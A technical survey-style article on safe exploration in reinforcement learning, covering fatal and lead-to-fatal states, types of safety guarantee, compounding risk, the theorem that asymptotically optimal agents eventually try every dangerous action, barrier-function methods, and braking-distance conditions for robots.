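# Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Limited Perception of Fatal States

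## Fatal states, warnings and kinds of guarantee

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and observing what follows. Researchers usually model the problem as a Markov decision process, which has a set S of possible states of the system, a set A of actions, a transition law that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward, a number that the agent receives after each action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The agent looks for the policy with the largest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards, usually weighted by a discount factor γ below 1 so that later rewards count for less.

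At first the agent doesn't know the transition law or the reward, or knows them only roughly, so it has to explore. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes exploration as taking actions that seem suboptimal given what the agent knows but help it learn about its environment. The agent poorly understands the consequences of these actions, and outside a video game a bad one may destroy it or trap it permanently. The paper gives the example of a cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

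The usual exploration rules don't account for this. Under ε-greedy, the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently rates best. Under R-max, it treats insufficiently tried actions as if they gave the highest possible reward. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call most exploration methods "blind to the risk of actions". Amodei and colleagues point out that methods following one exploratory plan over many steps may be worse still, since a consistently bad plan can do more harm than scattered random moves.

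Safe exploration means trying to learn without such accidents. The agent has to be safe before it knows what is dangerous, so its safety depends heavily on how much danger it can perceive in advance. Aerospace engineers at TU Delft studied this dependence in a series of papers from 2015 to 2018, ending with *Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers* by Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues. Their definitions are a convenient place to start.

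### Fatal and lead-to-fatal states

*A novel approach with safety metrics for real-time exploration of uncertain environments* (Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues, 2016) adds two functions to the Markov decision process. One is the fatal function F : S → {0, 1}, which equals 1 on fatal states and 0 elsewhere. A state is fatal if the agent must avoid it whatever reward might follow. The category is broad and includes a crash, an empty battery and an injury to a human user.

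That condition rules out simply attaching a large penalty to the dangerous states. If the penalty for going over a cliff is −1,000, enough reward elsewhere will outweigh it. An agent that learns from reward alone also has to go over the cliff to find out about the penalty.

The warning function W : S → {0, 1} equals 1 when the agent perceives danger within a known neighbourhood N(s) of its current state s. Mannucci and colleagues call this risk perception. With a sensor that makes no mistakes,

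W(s) = 1 if F(s′) = 1 for at least one state s′ in N(s), and W(s) = 0 otherwise.

The agent knows neither F nor W beforehand, but it knows the extent of the neighbourhood and reads the value of W at each state it visits. A reading of 0 means that no state in N(s) is fatal, while a reading of 1 means that at least one is, without identifying which.

Mannucci and colleagues define a lead-to-fatal state as a non-fatal state from which all possible future trajectories run into a fatal state. They took the idea from robotics, where Fraichard and Asama's *Inevitable collision states* (2004) had defined an inevitable collision state as one from which the robot eventually hits an obstacle whatever trajectory it follows. The point of the 2016 paper that matters most here is that risk perception can reveal fatal states but not lead-to-fatal ones, because the value of W depends on whether a fatal state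 is close, not on whether the agent can still avoid it.

Suppose a car is driving straight towards a cliff across an icy plateau. It cannot steer, and its brakes reduce its speed by one metre per second every second, so from speed v it needs v²/2 metres to stop. That is 50 metres at 10 m/s and 200 metres at 20 m/s. A sensor sounds when the edge is within 60 metres. At 10 m/s, this leaves the driver ten metres more than the car needs to stop. At 20 m/s, the car becomes lead-to-fatal at the 200-metre mark. If it keeps its speed, it travels for another seven seconds with F = 0 and W = 0 before the sensor sounds, although it can no longer avoid going over the edge. The sensor also sounds for a car moving at 2 m/s ten metres from the edge, even though that car needs only two metres to stop.

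In *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of his textbook on planning, LaValle derives the same v²/2 for a unit mass under a unit force. The doomed region therefore grows with the square of the speed, while the obstacle stays the same size. The region's shape can also differ from the obstacle's. In another of his examples, a small aeroplane flies into a cave with a network of corridors. If no action can then prevent a crash, the region includes every state inside the cave and every state outside from which the plane can no longer avoid entering. For a system without momentum, the region consists only of the obstacles.

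A simulation by Mannucci and colleagues illustrates the problem. A controller had to keep an aircraft within 80 feet of its starting altitude by moving the elevator, the control surface that pitches the nose, and it received a warning within 30 feet of either limit. The elevator changes the pitch rate, which then changes the angle of attack, which then changes the altitude. The controller compared short commands by how safe their predicted end states looked, and it predicted at most half a second ahead. In a typical run, the aircraft sank gently while every prediction looked safe. After about 13.5 seconds, no prediction looked safe, and the run soon failed. The controller completed 15.7% of its runs with the aircraft. Using the same way of rating states, it completed every run with a simulated quadrotor in a room, where steering acts quickly and the warning came 2.5 metres from the walls.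 The aircraft's failures were due as much to the short predictions as to the warning, but predicting further ahead would also have had a drawback. The controller had only a bounding model, which predicts a set of possible next states guaranteed to contain the true one, and these sets grow with every further step.

An explorer therefore needs a safe set, which is a set of states in which it can remain forever without meeting a fatal state. If transitions are deterministic, every state that is neither fatal nor lead-to-fatal belongs to a safe set, because some course of action from it never fails, and the states along that course form such a set. If transitions are random, there are also intermediate states, from which every policy carries some risk but none is certain to fail.

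### How perception falls short

The warning function assumes that the agent can perceive a lot. It works at a distance, is always correct, and has a range the agent knows. Perception can be more limited than this in several ways.

The agent may get no advance warning. The neighbourhood N(s) then contains only s, and the agent finds out that a state is fatal by entering it. At best it receives a damage signal, a yes-or-no reading after the action indicating whether harm occurred, which helps only if the agent survives the harm.

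The sensing range may be too short, as on the ice. Whether it is depends on speed, since 60 metres was ample at one speed and far too short at another. Fraichard, at the French institute Inria, treats how a self-driving vehicle's perception relates to the level of safety it can attain as a separate research question.

Observations may be ambiguous, so that several states look the same. If the car has no speedometer, a driver warned at 60 metres can't tell whether they can still stop. The agent then has only a belief, a probability distribution over the states it may be in. Ambiguity can persist even after the harm. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, a set of simulated robot tasks with irreversible accidents, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) criticise detectors that judge whether a change is reversible by testing whether a classifier can tell the state before it from the state after. An object on the floor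 beyond the robot's reach and an object resting harmlessly on the table both produce a series of identical states, so this test doesn't distinguish them.

Finally, the sensor may make mistakes. A false alarm keeps the agent out of states that it could have explored. A miss is worse, because the agent moves forward solely on the inference that nothing in N(s) is fatal when W(s) = 0. If the sensor can miss, that inference holds only with some probability.

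### Kinds of guarantee

"Safe" has at least five meanings in this literature. Let T be the step at which the agent first enters a fatal state (infinite if it never does), and let H be a number of steps.

| Guarantee | Condition |
|---|---|
| Certain | No course of events that the model allows leads to a fatal state |
| Almost sure | The probability that T is finite is 0 |
| High probability over a finite horizon | The probability that T ≤ H is at most δ |
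| Bounded expected number of failures | The expected number of visits to fatal states within H steps is at most ξ |
| Low total regret | The agent's expected shortfall in reward against the best policy grows more slowly than H |

Certain and almost-sure safety are equivalent in a model with finitely many states. A failure always happens after finitely many steps, so any possible route to a fatal state has positive probability, and safety with probability 1 means that failure is impossible. The two can differ when quantities are continuous, because a gust of exactly one particular strength is possible but has probability zero. They also require different knowledge, since a certain guarantee needs only the set of possible next states, not their probabilities.

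The high-probability guarantee requires the trajectory to stay in a given set over the entire horizon with probability at least 1 − δ (*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Because this condition is hard to optimise directly, algorithms often bound the expected number of visits to unsafe states instead. This substitution is justified because the probability of at least one visit never exceeds the expected number of visits (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024, *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*). For example, an agent with at most 0.01 expected visits has at most a 1% chance of visiting an unsafe state.

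How much protection the substitution gives depends on the threshold. A threshold of one expected visit permits a failure in every run. Many algorithms also discount the count, as they discount reward, which weakens the protection against later failures. With a discount factor of 0.99, a single visit at step 500 adds less than 0.007 to the total, so a policy that is certain to fail once at that step would satisfy a threshold of 0.01.

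Averages can also hide bad outcomes in the reward. García and Fernández reproduce an example by Heger in which two policies have expected returns of 311 + 2γ and 310 + 2γ. An agent that maximises expected return chooses the first policy, whose worst outcome is 44 + 2γ, even though the second always returns 310 + 2γ.

Of the five, only regret counts against an agent for doing nothing. An agent that never moves from a safe starting point meets the other four conditions but learns nothing. Low regret also requires safety. Suppose that falling into a trap adds c to the regret at every step from then on. An agent that falls in during the first half of a run of H steps then has regret of at least cH/2, so regret can grow more slowly than H only if the probability of an early fall shrinks towards zero as H increases. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) concludes that where irreparable errors are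 possible, no meaningful regret guarantee exists without an additional assumption, such as a known safe fallback action or a mentor the agent can ask.

### How risk compounds

A small risk per step is not a small risk. If the agent fails with probability p at each step, given that it has survived so far, it survives N steps with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of failure is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

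An ε-greedy agent that walks along a cliff edge with ε = 0.1 and four directions, one of them over the edge, has a risk of falling of p = 2.5% per step. The probability that it has fallen within 100 steps is 92%. Even a risk of one in 10,000 per step gives a 63% chance of failure over 10,000 steps. To keep the total risk below 1% over ten million steps, an ordinary length for a training run in simulation, the agent would need a risk per step of about one in a billion.

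Shaik and Venkataraman write the formula with a risk that varies from step to step and note that if it always stays above some fixed positive level, failure is eventually certain. Their experiments fit this result. They trained a simulated robot arm to move objects on a table, without putting back any that fell off, and moved the target positions closer and closer to the edge. The share of test runs that ended with the object permanently out of reach rose from 0.10 to 0.95. When they added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach, objects left the table just as often but the share was zero, so the cause was irreversibility rather than the difficulty of the task. The share was also zero for agents that the experimenters reset after every episode. Outside a simulator, however, not everything can be reset. Someone can put a fallen object back on the table but cannot undo a crash or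 an injury to a person.

An agent can keep its risk from compounding in two ways. It can reduce the risk it takes at each step quickly enough that the risks of all steps add up to at most δ, which keeps the chance of ever failing at or below δ. Or it can base all its decisions on the same uncertain fact, so that it runs the risk only once. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) proves a guarantee of this second kind. The agent estimates how safe each state is, with an error margin, and with probability at least 1 − δ all the margins are right at all times. If they are, every state it certifies is safe, by induction from a safe starting set. The chance of failure is therefore at most δ, however many steps the agent takes.

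### Less information never adds a safe policy

An agent's policy assigns an action to each history of observations and past actions. The agent cannot base its actions directly on the state of the world, which limits every method.

Removing information from an agent's observations can shrink its set of safe policies or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it. If one agent receives full observations and another receives the same observations with less information, for example with distances blurred or the warning signal missing, the first can discard the same information and follow any policy available to the second, with identical risk. This also holds if the second agent's sensor adds random errors, provided the first agent can add random errors of its own.

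A fork in a road shows how many safe policies an agent can lose when it cannot see a warning. One branch, left or right, ends in a cliff, and a sign shows which. The agent may go left, go right or stay. If it can see the sign, it has two safe choices for each reading, staying or taking the safe branch, so it has four safe policies. Without the sign, each branch is fatal in one of the two possible worlds, so the only policy safe in both is to stay, and the agent learns nothing about either road.

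A proof that no safe explorer exists for a good sensor therefore also applies to every degraded version of that sensor, and a method that is safe with a poor sensor is still available with a better one. However, this argument only concerns which policies exist, and a learning algorithm may still search them less effectively when it has more inputs.

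## What can be guaranteed when danger shows only once it is met

Suppose an agent can discover a fatal state only by entering it, and there is one action it has never tried. That action is fatal in the trap world and the best one available in the prize world, and the agent could be in either. The worlds are otherwise identical, so the agent cannot tell which one it is in without taking the action.

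A policy depends only on observations and past actions, so the probability p that the agent ever tries the action is the same in both worlds. The agent dies with probability p in the trap world and misses the prize with probability 1 − p in the prize world. These probabilities always add up to 1, so waiting longer or tossing a coin changes p but not the sum. If the designer allows a 1% risk of death in the trap world, the agent has at most a 1% chance of finding the prize in the prize world, and if the designer allows no risk, the agent never finds it.

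Assigning probabilities to the two worlds doesn't remove the problem. An agent that gives the trap world probability q runs an overall risk of qp, which is acceptable if q is below the permitted δ. But the agent can't lower q through its own exploration without trying the action, because both worlds predict the same observations until then. It needs information from another source, such as a sensor or someone who already knows whether the action is fatal.

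*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* contains an early version of the argument. The agent's first output sends it either to heaven, where every later reward is 1, or to hell, where every later reward is 0. A second environment swaps the effects of the two outputs, so no single system does well in both. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) quantifies the loss. If each of two actions is equally likely to be the right one, no algorithm can have an expected regret below H/2 over H steps.

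In these versions the agent has to go through one of two doors. If it can also stay where it is, it can survive but still cannot learn. *Learning When Not to Learn* proves this for an agent that may abstain in any round for a reward of zero, and whose inputs all lie far from the one case it knows to be good. In one world, committing gives a reward of 1 per round. In the other, a single commitment causes a loss proportional to the length of the run. Abstaining doesn't reveal which world the agent is in. If it never commits, it misses a reward of 1 per round in the good world, and if it commits even once, it takes the large loss in the bad one. Its worst-case regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

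Most regret guarantees in reinforcement learning assume that no mistake is irreversible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) lists the usual forms of this assumption. Either someone resets the agent periodically, or the process is communicating, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a stronger condition, ergodicity, as a common assumption. It requires every policy to get from any state to any other in a finite expected time. A process in which the agent can die satisfies neither condition. A less obvious form is to judge the agent only on what it does from its current position. An irreversible error then doesn't count against the agent, because the policy it is compared with also starts from the position the error led to.

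### Agents that eventually try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that even this lenient standard is dangerous. In their setting, the agent takes an action at each step and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The environment can be any whose probabilities a program can compute. It doesn't have to be Markov, may change over time, and is never reset. The value V^π(h) of a policy π after a history h is its expected discounted future reward, scaled so that a reward of 1 at every later step has value 1. V*(h) is the highest value any policy could achieve after h.

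An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap V*(h) − V^π(h) between the optimal value and its own policy's value, given its history h, tends to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time tends to zero, which allows occasional lapses. Both definitions measure the gap from the agent's own history, so an agent that has already fallen off a cliff can count as optimal if no policy could do better from there.

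The theorem assumes that values in the true environment never approach 1, so the agent cannot secure near-maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption No Heaven. It still allows individual rewards of 1 to occur infinitely often.

An event stays within the agent's reach, or is "accessible infinitely often", if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan of k steps would bring the event about with probability at least ε. By the theorem, under a strongly asymptotically optimal policy, every event, including the agent's destruction, will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible.

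The proof can be illustrated with an agent that can press a button whenever a light comes on, which happens from time to time. Suppose the agent presses the button n − 1 times and then never again. Now imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the nth press and then pays a reward of 1 forever. The agent never makes that press, so its experience is the same in both environments. In the imagined environment, pressing the button has value 1 whenever the light is on, but by the No Heaven assumption the agent's value stays below 1 by some margin. The gap between V* and V^π therefore never closes, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal there. This contradicts the assumption that the agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, since the imagined environment is computable. The agent must therefore press the button infinitely often.

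The same reasoning applies to any computable plan of finite length, a result Cohen and colleagues call the Try Everything lemma. The rest of the proof shows that risk compounds. If each press destroys the agent with probability at least ε, it survives n presses with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which tends to zero. This is the two-worlds argument with a new prize world for every number of attempts, because no number of failures proves that the next press won't yield the prize. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, so he could never find out.

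Cohen and colleagues leave "destroyed" undefined because the theorem holds for any event. It could mean that all future rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. "Incapacitated" means that destruction has become inaccessible: after some point, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring about its own destruction with even a small fixed probability. A chess program would lose nothing by this, but a person or an autopilot would lose a great deal of ordinary capacity. Cohen and colleagues compare this with mental hospitals, where even a pen gives patients the capacity to harm themselves. They acknowledge, however, that destruction could become inaccessible for esoteric reasons that don't amount to real incapacity.

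The result is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. It covers only dangers that the agent has opportunities to try with a positive long-run frequency, so such an agent may never try a rarer danger.

The theorem applies to existing designs such as Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq. A Thompson sampling agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts optimally for that environment for a while. BayesExp and Inq explore according to how much information they expect to gain. All three try everything even where the No Heaven assumption fails. Cohen and colleagues ran them in a simulated ten-by-ten grid, where each cell held a trap with probability 0.2 and falling into a trap gave a reward of −30 on every later step. They report that the agents explored until they fell into the traps.

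The theorem concerns the limit of infinite time and does not bound how soon the agent is destroyed, so an agent to which it applies could still survive for longer than it is needed. It also does not cover a danger that the agent can meet only a few times.

The proof's most demanding condition is that the agent has to do well in every computable environment. If the designer can rule out some environments, the proof may no longer apply, because the environment where the nth press leads to heaven may be one of those ruled out. For example, an agent that knows for certain that a particular warning means death ahead has no reason to consider an environment where walking past the warning brings reward forever.

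A designer can also give up asymptotic optimality. AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable environments, isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that has two actions. The familiar action yields a reward of 0.5. The unknown action either yields 0 for ever, which the agent gives a prior probability of 0.5, or yields 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the unknown action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. If a try fails at step 100, the probability that the action always yields 0 rises to 102/103. Another try would then lower the expected value to at most about 0.46, so the agent stops trying the unknown action.

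Stopping seems reasonable here, but it depends entirely on the prior. Early on, this agent does try the unknown action, and if there had been a trap there that the prior left out, the agent would have entered it. Cohen and colleagues instead propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor.

### When the agent survives the damage

In the cases so far, harm has permanently stopped the agent. If the agent survives the harm, or if someone can replace the agent, blind trials can reveal what is dangerous. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min et al., 2021) works out how much harm it takes to find this out.

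The analysis begins with a bandit problem, which has actions but no changing state. In each round, the agent pulls one of K machines, called arms, and observes a damage signal D, which is 1 if the pull caused damage. Arm a causes damage with an unknown probability μ_a on each pull, and in the strict version, an arm is unsafe if μ_a is greater than zero. The agent starts with all K arms as candidates, pulls only candidates, and drops an arm the first time it causes damage. It never drops a safe arm, because a safe arm never causes damage.

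Castellano and colleagues define exposure as the number of times the agent pulls an unsafe arm, whether or not harm follows. The number of pulls before an unsafe arm first causes damage, counting the damaging one, has a mean of 1/μ_a. Expected exposure is therefore at most

Σ 1/μ_a, summed over the unsafe arms,

however long the agent continues and however it chooses among the candidates. In an ordinary bandit problem regret keeps growing, because the agent can never be quite sure which arm has the highest mean. Exposure stays bounded because a single damage event settles the question for that arm.

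Suppose there are ten arms, three of them unsafe with damage rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The expected exposure is at most 10 + 5 + 2 = 17 pulls. If the agent continues long enough, exactly three pulls cause damage, one for each unsafe arm. The least dangerous of the three accounts for more than half the exposure because it takes the most pulls, on average, to cause damage.

The time needed to find all the unsafe arms depends on how the agent samples. Suppose it picks uniformly among the candidates and every unsafe arm has a damage rate of at least μ_low. With M unsafe arms among K, the chance of damage in a round is at least Mμ_low/K. After the first discovery it is at least (M − 1)μ_low/(K − 1), and so on. The expected number of rounds is therefore at most

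(1/μ_low) × [K/M + (K − 1)/(M − 1) + … + (K − M + 1)/1].

In the example this gives 10 × (10/3 + 9/2 + 8), or about 158 rounds. Castellano and colleagues simplify the bound to (M + (K − M) log(M + 1))/μ_low, which would give about 127, but the simplification is wrong. It requires the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M to be smaller than the natural logarithm of M + 1, but the sum is larger (1.83 against 1.39 for M = 3). If all three unsafe arms had a damage rate of 0.1, the agent would need 158 rounds on average, which exceeds the simplified bound.

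With the actual rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, an exact calculation gives an average of about 100 rounds. The first damage comes after 12.5 rounds on average, and the agent spends most of the remaining time waiting for the arm with a rate of 0.1 to cause damage. Once that is the only unsafe arm left among eight candidates, finding it takes another 80 rounds on average.

The agent can't tell when it has found every unsafe arm, since it doesn't know how many there are. If it knows that every unsafe arm has a damage rate of at least 0.1, harmless pulls can make it more confident that an arm is safe, because an unsafe arm has less than a 1% chance of causing no damage in 44 pulls. If damage rates can be arbitrarily small, no number of harmless pulls shows that an arm is safe. The "almost sure certainty" in the paper's title means that the agent eventually detects every unsafe arm with probability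 1, not that it avoids harm along the way.

The method is therefore useful only where the damage is tolerable. The agent identifies each unsafe arm only by suffering one damage event, so its expected number of failures is bounded, by three in the example. That is acceptable in a simulator, or in a workshop with three spare machines. An agent with one life doesn't survive the first event, so it can't use what it learns from it. If such an agent pulls arms uniformly in the example, it runs an 8% risk per pull and lasts 12.5 pulls on average.

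Requiring that an arm never cause damage is sometimes too strict, so Castellano and colleagues also treat a relaxed problem in which an arm is unsafe only if its damage rate exceeds a limit μ. Since a safe arm can now cause some damage, the agent keeps a score for each arm instead of dropping it at the first damage event. The score is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the arm's record at a damage rate of μ, divided by its probability at a slightly lower rate, μ − ε. It rises with every damage event and falls a little with every harmless pull, and the agent drops the arm when the score reaches log(1/α). If an arm's damage rate is μ − ε or less, the agent wrongly drops it with probability at most α.

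Tolerating some risk means that an unsafe arm causes more damage before the agent detects it. With μ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.05, an arm just over the limit takes between about 145 and 180 pulls on average to detect, and around 15 to 18 of them cause damage. Under the strict rule, the agent would have dropped it after about ten pulls and one accident. As expected, simulations with 1,000 arms by Castellano and colleagues showed that a larger α reduced exposure but made the agent discard more safe arms.

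### Damage that comes later

In most problems, as on the icy plateau, the harm doesn't follow the mistake at once. Castellano and colleagues handle such delays with what they call a barrier function. For a policy π, a state s and an action a, it is

B^π(s, a) = E[Σ log(1 − D)],

where the sum runs over all later steps, starting with action a in state s and following π afterwards. The logarithm is 0 on a step without damage and −∞ on a step with damage. The function therefore takes only two values. It is 0 if damage never occurs, with probability 1, and −∞ if there is any chance of damage at any later time.

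The optimal barrier function B*(s, a) is the largest value any policy achieves. If it is 0, the agent can take action a in state s and still avoid damage forever. If it is −∞, every policy the agent could follow afterwards carries some risk of damage. The states with at least one action for which B* = 0 form the largest safe set in the problem. This set excludes both states from which damage is certain and states from which the agent might still avoid it.

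The barrier function separates safety from reward. Castellano and colleagues prove that a policy's value under the no-damage constraint equals its ordinary expected return plus its barrier value, which is zero for a safe policy and −∞ for an unsafe one. Since rewards are bounded, no reward can make up for being unsafe. A finite penalty would not guarantee this. Because the barrier doesn't depend on reward, an agent can learn it without any task and reuse it for every later task in the same environment.

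To learn the barrier, the agent keeps a table with an entry for each pair of state and action, all initially 0. After taking action a in state s, arriving in s′ and reading the damage signal d, it makes the update

B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − d) + max B(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The entry drops to −∞ if damage occurred, or if the agent has already ruled out every action in s′. It never recovers, and the agent doesn't choose that action in that state again. The agent doesn't have to estimate any probabilities, because one bad outcome is enough to prove that the pair isn't perfectly safe.

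Through the second of these conditions, knowledge of danger spreads backwards from the damage, one step at a time. Castellano and colleagues sort the unsafe states into layers. In the innermost layer, every action may cause damage immediately. In the next, every action risks leading into the innermost layer, and so on outwards. The number of layers is the lag L. For a learner that can sample any pair at will, as in a simulator, and that samples uniformly among the pairs it hasn't ruled out, the expected number of samples until it has found every unsafe pair is at most

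(L + 1) × (|S||A|/ρ) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(|S||A|)).

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and ρ is a lower bound on all nonzero transition probabilities. The paper replaces the sum with a logarithm by the same faulty step as before, so only the version with the sum is safe to use. Exposure, now the number of times the agent takes an unsafe action in an unsafe pair, can't exceed the number of samples, so the bound covers it too. Castellano and colleagues describe the bound as loose.

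Lag raises exposure, as a simple case shows. Suppose an action leads into a chain of nine states with one action each, no way out, and damage at the end. On its first run, the agent takes ten unsafe steps but rules out only the last state. On the second run, it rules out the state before that. It needs ten runs to trace the danger back to the original mistake. If each run stops as soon as the agent reaches a state it has already ruled out, it takes 55 unsafe steps in all. An action certain to cause immediate damage would have taken one unsafe step to rule out.

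The method in *Assured RL*, an earlier paper by Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), includes stopping early in this way. In the chain, stopping early means only the first of the ten runs ends in damage, but someone has to lift the agent out because it can't leave by itself. Without a rescuer, all ten runs end in damage. Some of this damage occurs because the agent updates only one step at a time. If it stored its first run and applied the updates in reverse order, it could rule out the whole chain after a single accident.

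Learning the barrier often takes far fewer samples than learning the best policy. A standard sample bound for finding a near-optimal policy contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)³, which is one million when the discount factor γ is 0.99, while the barrier bound depends on 1/ρ and not on γ. This advantage disappears if a dangerous transition happens only once in a million tries, because the agent has to see the event before it can rule anything out.

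Castellano and colleagues extend the method to agents that can take a limited amount of damage. They add the remaining allowance to the state and count damage only when the agent exceeds that allowance, so the strict method applies again. In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), a follow-up by the same group, the barrier function depends on the remaining allowance k and equals −∞ when there is any chance of more than k further units of damage. This suits a robot that can survive three knocks, for example, but its designer must know that limit.

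### What the simulations found

Castellano and colleagues tested the 2020 version in a maze where the agent had to reach a goal without touching the walls. The shortest route went through a narrow corridor where two of the four moves hit a wall. A collision ended the episode, and the next episode began in the state just before the collision. The researchers trained 1,000 agents with ordinary Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the return of each action in each state, and 1,000 with Q-learning plus the barrier.

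Both groups took about the same time to learn to reach the goal. The number of collisions levelled off with the barrier but kept rising without it, even though the ordinary agents received a reward of −∞ for hitting a wall, because their random ε-greedy moves kept taking them into walls they already knew about. The barrier prevents repeat collisions, but it can't prevent the first one at each place. Some agents also settled on the longer route because the corridor had looked too dangerous while they were learning.

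The 2021 experiment used a robot moving at a constant 0.5 metres per second in a five-by-five square with an obstacle in the middle. The robot could steer but not stop, and its heading took time to follow the command, so a collision could become unavoidable before it touched anything. Castellano and colleagues divided its position and heading into 3,528 cells and allowed eight steering commands in each. They first let the robot learn the barrier over two million episodes from random starting points, and then gave it a goal in one corner.

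The robot with the barrier reached the goal in all 100 test runs at each stage of training examined. A robot with ordinary Q-learning reached it in only 49 of 100 runs after both 20,000 and 50,000 episodes. When both robots succeeded, the one with the barrier was usually faster, although it kept further away from the obstacle.

The comparison leaves out the training needed to learn the barrier. The successful robot practiced for two million episodes before its task began and learned where the walls were by hitting them. Each collision rules out one command in one cell, so there could be as many as 28,224 collisions. Dividing a continuous space into cells also weakens the proof, because a command that is safe from one position may be unsafe from another in the same cell. The experiment supports learning a barrier once, where collisions are harmless, and reusing it for many tasks. A physical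 robot could use a barrier learned in simulation only if the simulator had the same walls and steering, and it would encounter any danger missing from the simulator for the first time in reality.

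## How far ahead an agent must see

The agents in the previous section learned what was dangerous by suffering damage. An agent that senses danger at a distance can avoid even the first accident, but only if it can stop or turn away in time. This depends on its sensing range R, its reaction delay τ (the time between a hazard coming within range and the agent starting to respond), and its control authority (how sharply it can brake or turn).

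### The braking condition

Suppose an agent moving at speed v heads straight for a stationary hazard and detects it at distance R. During the delay it travels vτ. It then brakes with deceleration a and stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it travels another v²/(2a). It stops in time if

R ≥ vτ + v²/(2a).

Solving for v gives the top speed that a given range allows:

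v_max = √(a²τ² + 2aR) − aτ.

Without delay this is √(2aR). With a delay, the top speed stays below R/τ however strong the brakes are.

Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer, in *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles*, proved a more general condition. They used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. Their robot takes up to ε seconds between decisions, may accelerate at up to A during that time, and brakes with deceleration b. Obstacles move at no more than V. The robot may choose a new course only if its distance from the nearest obstacle exceeds

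v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv) + V(ε + (v + Aε)/b).

The first term is the braking distance. The second is the distance the robot travels before it reacts, plus the extra distance it needs to lose any speed it gained while reacting. The third is how far an obstacle can move towards the robot before the robot stops. With A = 0 and V = 0, the formula reduces to the braking condition. The proof holds for all values of these symbols, so a designer can insert the weakest braking expected on the actual floor. If a slippery patch might halve the braking force, the braking distance doubles.

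The right value for R may be much smaller than the sensor's maximum range. Kelly (1994) points out in *A Partial Analysis of the High Speed Autonomous Navigation* that a fast vehicle must be able to resolve the smallest obstacle that could endanger it. A sensor that detects a wall at 100 metres may detect a dangerous rock only at 20. In *Localization matters too*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) add a drone's error in estimating its own position to sensor range and latency as limits on its safe speed.

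An agent can also steer around a hazard without slowing down. *How Fast Is Too Fast?* works out how much perception latency a robot can tolerate when it steers around stationary obstacles. In a simplified calculation, a robot that has to move sideways by w, and can accelerate sideways at a, needs √(2w/a) seconds to do so. At speed v and with delay τ, it must therefore see v(τ + √(2w/a)) ahead, a distance that grows in proportion to speed rather than to its square. With w = 1 metre, a = 2 m/s² and no delay, steering takes 10 metres at 10 m/s and 20 metres at 20 m/s, while braking takes 25 and 100 metres.

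Steering only helps if there is free space next to the hazard. MIT News reports that Frazzoli and Karaman modelled flight through forests and found that every density of trees has a critical speed above which a bird is sure to crash. Better sensing doesn't remove this limit, because above the critical speed no endless collision-free path exists.

### A quadrotor in a room

The quadrotor task by Mannucci and colleagues shows how range, delay and control authority combine. The quadrotor starts in the middle of a room ten metres square, may fly at up to 1.2 m/s, and receives a warning within 2.5 metres of any wall. The controller has only a bounding model of how the quadrotor responds to commands, which puts its acceleration between 0.24 and 0.6 m/s² and its turn rate between 45 and 60 degrees per second.

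The distances below come from a simplified calculation using these parameters, not from the paper. They show how far the quadrotor must be from the walls when they come within range, if it is flying at 1.2 m/s and responds as weakly as the model allows.

| Manoeuvre | Towards one wall, head-on | Into a corner, along the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Brake, no delay | 3.0 m | 2.1 m |
| Brake, 1 s delay | 4.2 m | 3.0 m |
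| Turn, no delay | 1.5 m | 2.6 m |
| Turn, 0.5 s delay | 2.1 m | 3.0 m |

Braking from 1.2 m/s takes 1.2²/(2 × 0.24) = 3.0 metres, which is more than the 2.5 metres of warning. An agent that can only brake is safe only below √(2 × 0.24 × 2.5), or about 1.1 m/s. If the acceleration were known to be 0.6 m/s², the limit would be 1.7 m/s, so uncertainty about the quadrotor lowers the safe speed by more than a third.

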